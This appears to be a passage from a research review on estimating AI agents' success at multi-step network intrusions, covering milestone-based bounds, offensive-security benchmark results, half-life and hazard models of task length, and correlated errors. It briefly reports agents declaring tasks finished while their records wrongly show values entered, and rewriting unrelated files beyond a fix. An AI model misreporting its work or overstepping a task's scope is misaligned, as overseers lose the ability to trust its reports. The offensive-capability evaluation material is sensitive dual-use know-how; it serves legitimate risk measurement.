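The agent-script task shows how much the starting point can matter. Only seven of 100 tries passed the first milestone, all with poor solutions. Continuing from those solutions gave the estimate of 0.1%. When the researchers started the second milestone from a human-written solution instead, the estimate rose to 4.3%. The figure from the complete runs was 1% under the strict rule.

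The network can also differ from the one in the separate tests. Jiang and colleagues built 1,840 candidate ranges by joining vulnerable systems that an agent had already broken into one at a time. Each break-in appeared to provide what the next one needed, but an agent with written instructions for every break-in completed the whole path in 62.4% of the ranges. In a closer study of 200 candidates, the researchers attributed 77 first-attempt failures to the agent's execution and 24 to conflicts that appeared only when the systems were joined. For example, a network rule might block a connection the attack needs, or the captured machine might lack a necessary tool.

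Irregular's CyScenarioBench appears to offer the clearest evidence that testing phases separately overstates an agent's ability. Irregular also gives models isolated tasks in attacking networks, exploiting software flaws and avoiding detection. The results below come from Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.2-Codex and its two later reports, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* and *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

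| Model | Network attack tasks | Software flaw tasks | Evasion tasks | Scenarios, average success | Scenarios solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 79% | 80% | 49% | 0% | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 91% | 56% | 28% | 7 of 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 100% | 52% | 59% | 9 of 10 |

Irregular attributes GPT-5.2-Codex's failures to difficulty in sequencing and adapting techniques, not to missing skills. But compounding errors might explain much of the result, since ten independent steps that each succeed 79% of the time would all succeed only 9% of the time. This explanation fits GPT-6 Astra less well, because it never failed at two of the three kinds of task but still failed 41% of the time on the scenarios. However, the isolated tasks are not the scenarios' own steps, which may be harder, and weak evasion could account for some of the failures.

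A model that can't combine its skills is less dangerous than its task scores suggest. Irregular's working draft on the benchmark nevertheless concludes from such failures that task-only tests "underestimate operational risk". The claim is more convincing if it refers to changes in risk. In Irregular's comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Astra, average success on the scenarios rose from 27% to 59%, while network attack scores rose only from 94% to 100% and evasion scores from 51% to 52%. An evaluator who relied on either of those task scores would have missed most of the improvement.

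A closer comparison comes from defensive work. Shi, Rheem and colleagues (2026), in *CyberGym-E2E*, asked agents to find a software bug, demonstrate it with an input that crashes the program, and repair it. In a separate test, they supplied the bug and the crash report and asked only for the repair. Multiplying the rate of finding bugs by the rate of repairing supplied ones gives a prediction for the whole job:

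| Model | Finds a bug | Repairs a supplied bug | Product | Finds and repairs a bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.9% | 87.1% | 59.1% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.7% | 84.1% | 33.4% | 37.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.9% | 82.3% | 20.5% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.1% | 77.4% | 14.0% | 10.6% |

The product is too low for the first two models and too high for the others. GPT-5.4 repaired 97% of the bugs it had found itself, perhaps because it already understood them or because the bugs it could find were easier to repair. Sonnet 4.5 repaired only 59% of its own. In the full job, finding and repairing shared one budget of $10 and 90 minutes, so a slow search left less time and money for the repair. Agents also often found a different bug from the supplied one, so the two tests often measured repairs of different bugs.

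### Whether the results carry over

The milestone method assumes that an agent succeeds as often from a prepared start as from the states it reaches by itself. Those states vary, so the rate that belongs in the product is an average:

rate at a phase = sum over states of (share of arrivals in that state × success rate from that state)

If half of an agent's runs reach a phase with a full map of the network and succeed 80% of the time, and half reach it with a partial map and succeed 30% of the time, the phase's actual success rate is 55%. A test that always supplies the full map would give 80%. Over four such phases, the predicted success rate would be 41% instead of 9%.

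Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call their version the transport assumption. They want an upper bound, so they assume only that success rates from prepared starts are at least as high as those in real use, whatever happened earlier. If a prepared start makes the work too easy, the bound is higher than necessary but still valid. A missed route can make the bound false, so missing a route is the more serious error for someone who wants to show that an agent is safe.

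An evaluator can test the assumption by saving the state whenever an agent reaches a milestone in a complete run, then comparing continuations from those states with continuations from the clean start. The saved state has to include more than files. *Belayer (2026)*, a system for recovering interrupted training runs, pairs the model's logged context with the sandbox's files and running processes, but its guarantee does not cover outside services that the agent can change. In a cyber range, the evaluator would have to save every machine at the same moment, including any alarms the agent had set off. *Branching Policy Optimization (2026)*, which trains agents on branches from saved points, treats a snapshot as typically taking far fewer resources than a full run, but assumes that the restored copy behaves like the original.

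In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) test a restored state by replaying the remaining actions of a successful recording from it and checking whether the task still succeeds. Comparing screens isn't enough, because two computers can show the same screen while a hidden configuration file differs. The researchers first discard any recording that doesn't succeed every time they replay it, since otherwise a failure wouldn't show that the restored state was wrong.

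The evaluator can also find out why the agent's own states are harder. *Returning to Development States (2026)* describes a system that restores the whole machine from an earlier coding run but gives it to an agent with a fresh context, so the new agent inherits the old one's changes but not its beliefs. Comparing results from this start with results from a clean one would show how much the changes matter. Adding the original context would then show the effect of what the old agent had learned or misunderstood.

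An evaluator needs about 140 tries from each kind of start to detect a drop in success rate from 80% to 65% four times out of five, at the usual 5% significance level. The tries should come from many different runs, because repeated continuations of one run mainly measure the quality of that run. The seven saved states in the agent-script task were too few to represent everything the agent might have done.

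On the most difficult tasks, an agent may not complete the first phase, which leaves no states to save. The Gemini models never passed the first milestone of "Implement paper", so nobody could know in what state they would have started the second. An evaluator could instead use states from a stronger agent, or deliberately damage the clean start by removing part of the map or adding a false note, and measure how far the success rate falls.

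## Does the chance of failure stay constant as a task goes on?

Every prediction described so far depends on a list of phases or milestones, and a different list can give a different prediction. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a model that needs no list, because it multiplies probabilities over time instead of over phases. If the model held for intrusions, an evaluator could predict an agent's chance of success from only its half-life and the time a person would take to carry out the attack.

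### Ord's half-life

Ord assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, however far it has already got. He counted the minutes a skilled person would need for the work, not the agent's own running time. Statisticians call the chance of failing in the next unit of work, given no failure so far, the hazard. A constant hazard produces the same curve as radioactive decay:

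S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

S(t) is the agent's success rate on tasks that would take a person a time t, and h is the half-life, the length of task that the agent completes half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour completes 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. Doubling the length always squares the success rate:

S(2t) = 2^(−2t/h) = (2^(−t/h))² = S(t)²

In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

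The half-life also fixes how long a task an agent can complete at any other level of reliability. For 80%, setting 2^(−t/h) equal to 0.8 and taking logarithms gives t/h = ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32, so the agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life. For 90% the fraction is about 1/7, and for 99% about 1/70, so an agent with a one-hour half-life is 99% reliable only on tasks of 52 seconds or less.

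This model's prediction doesn't depend on how the task is divided. An hour's work gives the same product whether it counts as one task, four quarter-hours, or a half-hour and thirty separate minutes, because the times in the exponent always add up to an hour. An evaluator therefore can't lower the prediction by listing more steps. Using the model also means accepting that ten minutes of human work carry the same risk of failure at any point in the task. In the wholesaler's network, ten minutes of checking which machines respond would be as risky as ten minutes of breaking into the web server.

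### METR's time horizons

Ord's evidence came from METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley that measures what AI agents can do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The shortest took people a second and the longest 30 hours. For most tasks the researchers timed skilled professionals and averaged the successful attempts, and for the rest they estimated the time. They ran each agent about eight times on each task and fitted a curve to its success rates:

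S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

As before, h is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, which METR calls the 50% time horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks the agent can do, not how long it can work unattended. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

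Ord drew exponential curves through the same data and judged that they fitted about as well as METR's, although they have one adjustable number per agent instead of two. He called the result suggestive and left a formal comparison to others. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A constant hazard predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, well within the margin of error. Across all their models, though, Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard predicts about three times.

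Ord argued that if the hazard is constant, long tasks are probably chains of subtasks in which failing any one fails the whole task, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seemed to behave differently. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, they would succeed on only 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Perhaps people are better at correcting their errors. Ord also pointed out that the human data combined people of different abilities, which would make the success rate fall more slowly than a constant hazard predicts, even if each person's hazard were constant.

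### The case for a falling failure rate

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, the usual next step in survival analysis when a constant hazard looks too simple. It adds one number, k (unrelated to the k in pass@k), to Ord's formula:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k = 1, this is Ord's model, and the hazard is constant. If k is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, for example because agents repair their errors. If k is above 1, the hazard rises. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model he tested. They were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people.

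Less than two weeks later, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord gave up the assumption of a constant hazard rate. The value of k was significantly below 1 for every model, which convinced him. The better fit alone would not have done so, since a formula with an extra parameter always fits at least as well.

The change matters most on tasks much longer or shorter than the 50% horizon. On tasks four times as long as the horizon, a constant hazard gives a 6% success rate, while k = 0.6 gives 20% and the human value of 0.37 gives 31%. On tasks a quarter as long as the horizon, the figures are 84%, 74% and 66%. An agent with a one-hour horizon and k = 0.6 would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard.

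Nobody can check that last figure against METR's data. Hamilton compared the Weibull curve with METR's own and found that each fitted better for seven models. METR (2026), a research note on METR's modelling choices, also found that the two curves predicted results on unseen tasks about equally well. Yet according to Ord, the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's curve does. Another METR note, on the limits of time horizons, estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR (2026) has about 230 tasks across all lengths.

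Hamilton's more basic worry was that longer tasks in these data are generally also harder, so nobody can separate the effect of length from the effect of difficulty.

### Different tasks, one curve

METR's curve compares success on short tasks with success on other, longer tasks. It doesn't follow any one task from beginning to end. Suppose that at every length half the tasks are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 70%:

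| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 9% | 45% | 25% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 3% | 38% | 16% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 1% | 33% | 12% |

The failure rate is constant within each task, but across all tasks it appears to fall from 40% to 12% an hour. The agent succeeds at hardly any of the long hard tasks, so almost all of its successes at four hours are on easy ones, and the apparent rate approaches the easy tasks' 10%.

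Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) criticised METR's model for ignoring differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, and found that including them changed the 80% horizons by about a factor of ten.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that if β in METR's formula is 1 or less, some mixture of tasks with constant hazards reproduces the curve exactly. The paper then gives the hazard within each task a Weibull shape k, multiplied by a difficulty that varies from task to task. Under that model, every k from β upwards can produce the same curve. A curve with β = 0.8 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls within each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2), and more data of the same kind would not distinguish between them. The condition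 β ≤ 1 holds whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues reported 50% horizons four to six times as long as the 80% horizons, which meets this condition.

The same limit applies to Hamilton's estimates. A Weibull fit that gives k = 0.6 across different tasks shows only that k within each task is at least 0.6. Zhao also simulated an agent with a constant hazard on tasks of varying difficulty. An ordinary Weibull fit to the results gave k = 0.53, which is lower than the values that had changed Ord's mind. Ord's original model may therefore still be right about individual tasks.

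### What repeated runs add

METR runs each agent several times on each task, and the results tend to match. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the model had had an even chance of success on each run, six runs of a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

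Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, measured how often repeated runs of the same task agreed, across 26 AI models and 228 tasks. For 83% of model-task pairs, every run had the same result. A fitted curve that treats runs as independent, with a success rate set only by the model and the time the task takes a human, predicts about 60%, which is already high because many tasks are far too easy or far too hard for a given model. The extra agreement means that whether an agent can do a task depends a lot on things other than the task's length. It also means that eight runs of one task give much less information than single runs of eight tasks.

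Zhao used this agreement to recover what the curve alone can't show. In his model, an agent completes a task of length t and difficulty Z with probability exp(−Z(t/s)^k), where s is a constant that sets the time scale. If two runs of the task are independent, both succeed with the square of that probability, exp(−2Z(t/s)^k). Since 2 equals (2^(1/k))^k, this is also the chance that one run succeeds on an equally difficult task 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaging over all difficulties gives a formula for the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed:

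m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

With a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to complete a one-hour task twice in a row as it is to complete a two-hour task once. In a Weibull model with k = 2, where the hazard rises as the task goes on, completing a one-hour task twice in a row is as likely as completing a single task of only 1.41 hours.

On the curve with β = 0.8, at the task length where a single run succeeds half the time, two runs at the same task both succeed 33% of the time if k = 0.8, 36% if k = 1 and 43% if k = 2. The figure would be 50% for an agent that always solved some tasks and never solved the others.

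More agreement between runs points to a rising hazard. Close agreement means that tasks of the same length differ a lot in difficulty, and these differences flatten the curve of success against task length. Success on each individual task must therefore fall more steeply than the observed curve.

### The reanalysis of METR's data

Zhao applied the formula to METR's two public sets of run-by-run results, which have 170 and 228 tasks and share 155 of them. He estimated 1/k, which is above 1 when the hazard falls during a task and below 1 when it rises. No model's 95% interval was entirely above 1 in any of his main analyses, so the data don't show a falling hazard, though they don't rule one out for every model.

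For the strongest models, those with horizons of at least 100 minutes, many intervals lay entirely below 1:

| Runs and tasks included | Older data: intervals below 1 | Newer data: intervals below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 models | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches of runs | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks timed on people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated times | Not available | 0 of 6 |

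In the older data, GPT-5's runs from different batches gave 1/k = 0.30, or a k of about 3.3 (interval 1.9 to 8.1). In the newer data, its k was about 2.2. The two lower rows have a serious weakness, because the newer result depends on combining tasks for which METR measured human completion times with tasks for which it estimated them, and Zhao couldn't establish why.

The estimates also depend on assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. Runs of the same task must be independent apart from the task's difficulty. If a faulty server spoils several runs launched together, their results match for a reason unrelated to the task, and the hazard wrongly appears to rise. Zhao compared runs from different batches to avoid this, but some causes of matching results may affect every batch. The number of times METR reran a task must not depend on difficulty in a way that changes with task length, and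 the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. Zhao also reports a separate interval for each model and analysis without correcting for the number of intervals, so some could lie below 1 by chance.

Zhao showed that the test for a rising hazard doesn't need the Weibull shape, but his estimator still relies on METR's curve for the success rates across tasks. Nguyen and Fithian give a reason to doubt that curve. When they let its shape vary, they found that tasks taking people two minutes were about as hard for AI models as tasks taking 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Their curves also predicted results on unseen tasks better than the standard curve on all 12 measures. Zhao's main result for the strongest models still held when he dropped the tasks shorter than eight minutes, with four of five intervals below 1 in the older data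 and nine of ten in the newer. When he tried the analysis without assuming a curve, the intervals were too wide to support a conclusion.

### Two readings of a k above 1

If k really is above 1 for the strongest models, these agents may become more likely to fail as they work through a task. An early misreading might lead to a wrong plan, which then causes further mistakes. This interpretation assumes that the first two hours of a four-hour task are as risky as a complete two-hour task. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption, and it can't be tested with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths.

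METR's choice of tasks makes it doubtful that the chance of failure stays constant. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. A four-hour task of this kind may be harder than a two-hour one from the first minute.

The other possibility is that human time is only a loose measure of difficulty for an AI agent. A job that takes a person twice as long might be four times as hard for the agent. The risk of failing a task would then grow faster than in proportion to human time, even if the agent's chance of failing at any moment stayed the same throughout the task. Nguyen and Fithian's flat stretch between two and 30 minutes shows that the relation between human time and difficulty for an agent isn't simple.

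The times are also imprecise. In its note on modelling choices, METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its researchers' estimates within a factor of four. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. According to Zhao, random errors in the recorded times would, if anything, hide a rising hazard, so they don't account for his result.

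Choosing between these interpretations requires testing agents on the same task at several lengths. Zhao suggests giving them successively longer opening parts of one task, running each part repeatedly, and deliberately inserting errors to see how they affect later work.

### The tenth step of one attack

Suppose an agent completes a particular ten-step attack in half its runs, and each step would take a person 12 minutes. The attack is then as long as the agent's two-hour half-life. Three values of k give the same complete-run success rate but very different failure rates at each end of the attack:

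| Failure rate over the attack | Chance of failing at the first step | Chance of failing at the tenth step, if reached |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 16% | 4% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 7% | 7% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 1% | 12% |

An evaluator can't determine which row applies from a half-life fitted to mixed software tasks. Treating the steps as ten separate short tasks doesn't solve the problem, because multiplying their success rates gives the rate for the whole task only if the hazard is constant. For example, a fitted Weibull curve with k = 0.6 that gives a 50% chance of success on a two-hour task gives 84% on a 12-minute task, and multiplying ten of those together gives 17%.

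The half-life may also be wrong for an intrusion. METR's suite includes cybersecurity tasks, but they are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Using the same method on other kinds of work, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software tasks. The suite is also largely too easy for the strongest current models. Since May 2026, METR has described measurements above 16 hours as unreliable, and the newest models in Zhao's analysis date from February 2026.

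Counting failures in a cyber range avoids the conversion to human time, but differences between ranges can still distort the result. In the ranges of Jiang and colleagues, Kimi-K3 failed about twice as often at the first machine as at each later one it reached. The agent's earlier work may have helped it at later machines. But each run took place in a different range, so many runs in hard ranges may have ended at the first machine, and the runs that reached later ones may have been mostly in easier ranges.

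To measure the failure rate at the tenth step of an attack, evaluators need to run that attack many times and count the failures at each step among the runs that reached it. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a statistical version of this count on runs of up to 20 steps. It models the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends the run, and gives each step its own base rate, so the hazard can rise, fall or do both. With 200 runs of the ten-step attack above, a little over 100 would reach the last step. The standard error of the measured failure rate there would be two or three percentage points, small enough to distinguish 4% from 12%.

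## Correlated errors

Counting failures at each step shows where an agent becomes more or less reliable during an attack, but not why. Steps may succeed or fail together because of something they share, such as a network full of software that the agent handles badly. An early mistake may also make later steps harder, as when an agent records the wrong owner for a password and then tries it in the wrong places. People call both correlated errors, but they have opposite effects when multiplying the steps' success rates to predict the success of the whole attack. A shared cause makes the prediction too low if it uses average success rates, while early mistakes make it too high if each step's rate was measured from a clean, prepared start.

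### Shared causes

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on many networks that each take ten steps to get through. In half of them, the agent succeeds at each step 99% of the time, perhaps because its tools suit the software there. In the other half, it succeeds 50% of the time. Within any one network, the steps are independent. The average success rate at each step is 74.5%, which would give a 5% chance of completing all ten steps (0.745^10). But the agent completes 90% of its runs in the easy networks (0.99^10) and about one in a thousand in the hard ones (0.5^10), so it completes 45% of its runs overall.

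The average of 0.745 applies to prepared starts, which let the agent try the tenth step even in networks where it would almost never get that far. In complete runs, those in hard networks mostly end early, like the hard tasks in the mixture above, so the success rate among runs that reach a given step rises from 0.745 at the first step to 0.99 at the tenth.

The same thing happens whenever the networks that are easier at one step are also easier at the others. Let p1 and p2 be the agent's success rates at two steps in a given network, and let E stand for the average over networks. Pick two networks, A and B, at random. If neither is easier at one step and harder at the other, then

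(p1(A) − p1(B)) × (p2(A) − p2(B)) ≥ 0

because the two brackets never have opposite signs. Multiplying out and averaging over all pairs of networks gives 2E[p1 × p2] − 2E[p1] × E[p2] ≥ 0. The left-hand average, E[p1 × p2], is the true chance of completing both steps in a random network, so the true chance is at least the product of the averages. To add a third step, treat p1 × p2 as a single rate and repeat the argument. For n steps:

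E[p1 × … × pn] ≥ E[p1] × … × E[pn]

The inequality can reverse if the networks that are easy at one step are hard at another. A small company might have a badly maintained website but too few machines for the agent to find a password on. If the agent's success rates at the two steps are 0.9 and 0.3 in half the networks and 0.3 and 0.9 in the rest, multiplying the averages gives 36%, but the true rate of completing both steps is 27%.

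An evaluator can avoid this bias by multiplying the rates within each network and then averaging the products. Even one try per step in each network gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. The share of networks in which all ten separate tries succeed estimates the 45%. However, the evaluator has to test every step in every network. Someone who measures first access on one set of exercises and lateral movement on another can't tell whether the same networks would be hard for both.

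Differences between targets can be large. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) analysed 22 models that had each attempted 108 office, web and data tasks three times. As in METR's data, repeated runs tended to agree. Of the model-task pairs, 12.5% succeeded all three times and 65% failed all three times. If every run had had the same independent chance of success, those figures would have been about 1% and 45%. Part of the gap reflects differences in strength between models, and Lee's figures describe whole runs, not steps. Still, an average over such varied pairs is a poor guide to how the agent would do on any one of them.

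### Damage from steps that succeeded

Now suppose every network is equally hard, and the agent succeeds at each step 95% of the time from a clean start. Each completed step has a 10% chance of leaving a hidden problem, such as a wrong entry in the agent's notes, which lowers the success rate to 70% at every later step. Multiplying the ten clean-start rates gives 60%, but the agent completes only 32% of its runs.

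If none of the states in which the agent actually reaches a step is better than the clean start, the conditional rate there can't exceed the clean-start rate q, and so

P(all succeed) ≤ q1 × q2 × … × qn

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues rely on this inequality for their upper bound. It applies within a single network, or across networks that are equally hard for the agent. If difficulty varies, an evaluator should calculate the bound for each network and then average the results. Otherwise a shared cause can push the true rate above the product of the average clean-start rates.

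Damage from a step lowers the complete-run success rate only if the agent completed that step. If every step is necessary, a run that fails one has already failed, so later mistakes don't change the result. Completed steps include those that took several tries, and the failed tries may have confused the agent or alerted a defender.

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026), in *ChainSWE*, made this kind of comparison with coding agents. They had seven models repair 100 sequences of related software bugs, averaging about three bugs each, under two conditions. In clean starts, the agent received a program in which the original developers' repairs had already fixed the earlier bugs. In continuous runs, the agent's own earlier repairs stayed in place, whether or not they were correct. The share of bugs repaired fell from 58.9% with clean starts to 36.5% in continuous runs, but the share of sequences in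 which the agent repaired every bug fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%.

The two results differ because most of the lost repairs were probably in sequences that had already failed. Predicting from clean starts gives 20%, slightly above the actual 17%. Multiplying the success rates from the continuous runs, at 36.5% for each of three repairs, gives about 5%. This is far too low because those rates include bugs that the agent attempted after failing an earlier one.

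In one sequence, the developers' repair changed four files, but the agent also rewrote three unrelated ones. A later bug involved two of the rewritten files, and all eight of its tests failed. The agent repaired 36.9% of bugs when its conversation was preserved from one bug to the next, which was almost no different from when it wasn't, so the damage seems to have been mainly in the program and not in the agent's memory. The researchers kept only sequences in which a reference model could repair more than half the bugs from clean starts. This removed the hardest sequences, so the results probably understate the effect of shared causes.

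### Self-conditioning

Errors can also spread through the record of an agent's earlier work, which the model reads before each new action. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied this with a simple task in which a model was given a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but by the 15th turn, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

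The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An earlier mistake therefore couldn't make a later turn wrong through arithmetic alone, but accuracy still fell as the task went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer or because it contained more mistakes. To separate the two explanations, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with invented ones, varied the share of errors among them and measured accuracy at turn 100.

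With an error-free history, the largest models were still nearly perfect at turn 100, so length alone barely reduced their accuracy. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell in both large and small models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce a likely continuation of a text will tend to follow a series of mistakes with more mistakes.

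Qwen3 models that reasoned at length before answering were an exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. They could ignore the earlier answers in this task because the word list and all the earlier words were still in the text. An agent with a wrong map of a network can't correct it from its notes and would have to explore the network again.

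Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in published records of failed runs on more realistic tasks. They estimated that something similar happened in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on an online-shopping benchmark and 48% on a text-based household game. These estimates are much weaker evidence than the experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a finished transcript can't distinguish what caused a failure from what merely accompanied it.

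Lee's data offer another indirect test. Lee called a tool "canonical" for a task if more than half of the successful runs by other model families had used it. Among models that sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed at the same task, using a non-canonical tool made the next call 22.7 percentage points more likely to be non-canonical. This comparison holds the model and the task fixed, so it excludes the most obvious shared causes. But an unusual tool is not necessarily a mistake, and a reasonable detour may take several calls. The effect was also nearly as strong in runs that succeeded (20.7 points) as in runs that failed (24.7), which means that much of it was harmless.

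### Contextual drag

A wrong solution can also mislead a model that is trying to check it. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks: four sets of competition mathematics problems, two sets of general questions, a code-reasoning test and a number puzzle. Each model attempted the problems either from scratch or after reading one or two wrong solutions, which it was told to check first. The wrong solutions came from strong open-weight models (models that anyone can download), and the researchers used only problems that those models solved some of the time.

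Accuracy fell by around 10 to 20 percentage points for most of the open-weight models, and by more for some. These are averages over the four mathematics sets for seven of the models:

| Model | From scratch | After one wrong solution | After two wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 94% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96% | 93% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 83% | 83% |
| Nemotron-32B | 76% | 62% | 57% |
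| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 36% | 36% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51% | 18% | 21% |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini models had small or no drops, depending on the problem set, which is a reason not to apply a 10 to 20 point penalty to every agent. The results don't show that stronger models would avoid larger drops on harder work. Cheng and colleagues tested these three, which are all older models, only on mathematics, with 10 to 21 problems in each set, and the Gemini models solved nearly all of them.

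Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. The researchers compared the structure of answers to the number puzzle, which asked the models to make 24 from four given numbers. Even when the models had been warned, their new attempts resembled the wrong solution more closely than attempts made from scratch did. Training GPT-OSS-20B to start afresh after finding an error raised its accuracy on one mathematics set from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% when it had no wrong solution to read.

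Qwen3-32B lost 16 points here, although wrong answers had not affected Qwen3 reasoning models in the running-total task. The difference may come from what the models read. Sinha and colleagues showed the models only wrong totals, which were easy to ignore, whereas Cheng and colleagues gave them a plausible argument and told them to examine it. An intrusion agent's record contains both kinds of material, such as a mistaken password entry and a long explanation of why a machine must be the right target.

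Reasoning also doesn't guarantee that an agent will notice when something has gone wrong. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from the same three families, using tools with deliberate faults. Across 450 matched pairs of runs, the reasoning models detected the fault 9 percentage points less often. They changed their next action 10 percentage points more often but were no better at recovering.

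### False records and real changes

Errors in arithmetic and exam problems exist only in the text, but an intrusion agent also changes the machines it works on, and its record of those changes may be false. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) paused an agent just after it had changed a database in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email. They then varied whether the change was really there and whether the agent's record reported success or failure. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each combination, in 1,040 runs over 65 tasks.

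| State of the database | Tasks completed if the record reports success | Tasks completed if it reports failure |
|---|---|---|
| Change missing | 28% | 45% |
| Change present | 49% | 38% |

A false report of success lowered performance by 17 percentage points, and a false report of failure lowered it by 10. Some of this may come from the wording, because the failure message included a statement that no data had changed, while the success message sometimes included useful details such as the number of a sent email. For six of the eight models the researchers tested, the 97.5% interval supported the conclusion that the report's effect depended on the state of the database.

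Pakhomov and colleagues also used a second benchmark, in which an agent fills in a plan such as a week of meals. They started from 319 states in which the agent had entered a wrong value. After a note that pointed out the error and gave the right value, 66% of the next entries ended up correct, compared with 51% after an irrelevant note. When the researchers rewrote the record as if the agent had entered the right value, but left the wrong value in the plan, the share fell from 50% to 44%.

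An evaluator who prepares a start by giving the agent tidy notes, but leaves the network as an earlier agent left it, may create a worse start than the earlier agent's own messy notes would have. Success rates from such a prepared start therefore can't serve as an upper bound. Such mismatches also arise without tampering. In the runs from which the researchers took their states, agents declared the task finished 1,074 times, and in 393 of those cases the plan contained a wrong value that the agent's own record showed as successfully entered.

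### The shortfall in *Beyond pass@1*

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) concluded in *Beyond pass@1* that errors are positively correlated, after finding that an agent did worse on long tasks than it would have if its errors were independent. They tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. One model, Qwen3 30B, succeeded in 75.8% of its runs on tasks that take people up to five minutes. Treating tasks of 30 minutes to two hours as four times as long, the researchers predicted a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33.0%, but the actual rate was 22.2%. They attributed the gap to agents remaining confused once they became confused.

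But if the success rate at each step stays the same, positive correlation between steps raises the chance of completing them all. The chance that two steps both succeed is the product of their success rates plus their covariance, which is positive when they tend to succeed or fail together. The same is true of a longer task in which a confused agent tends to stay confused. Suppose an agent fails 10% of its steps overall, but 55% of those that follow a failure and 5% of those that follow a success. It gets through ten steps without a failure 57% of the time, compared with 35% if its failures were independent.

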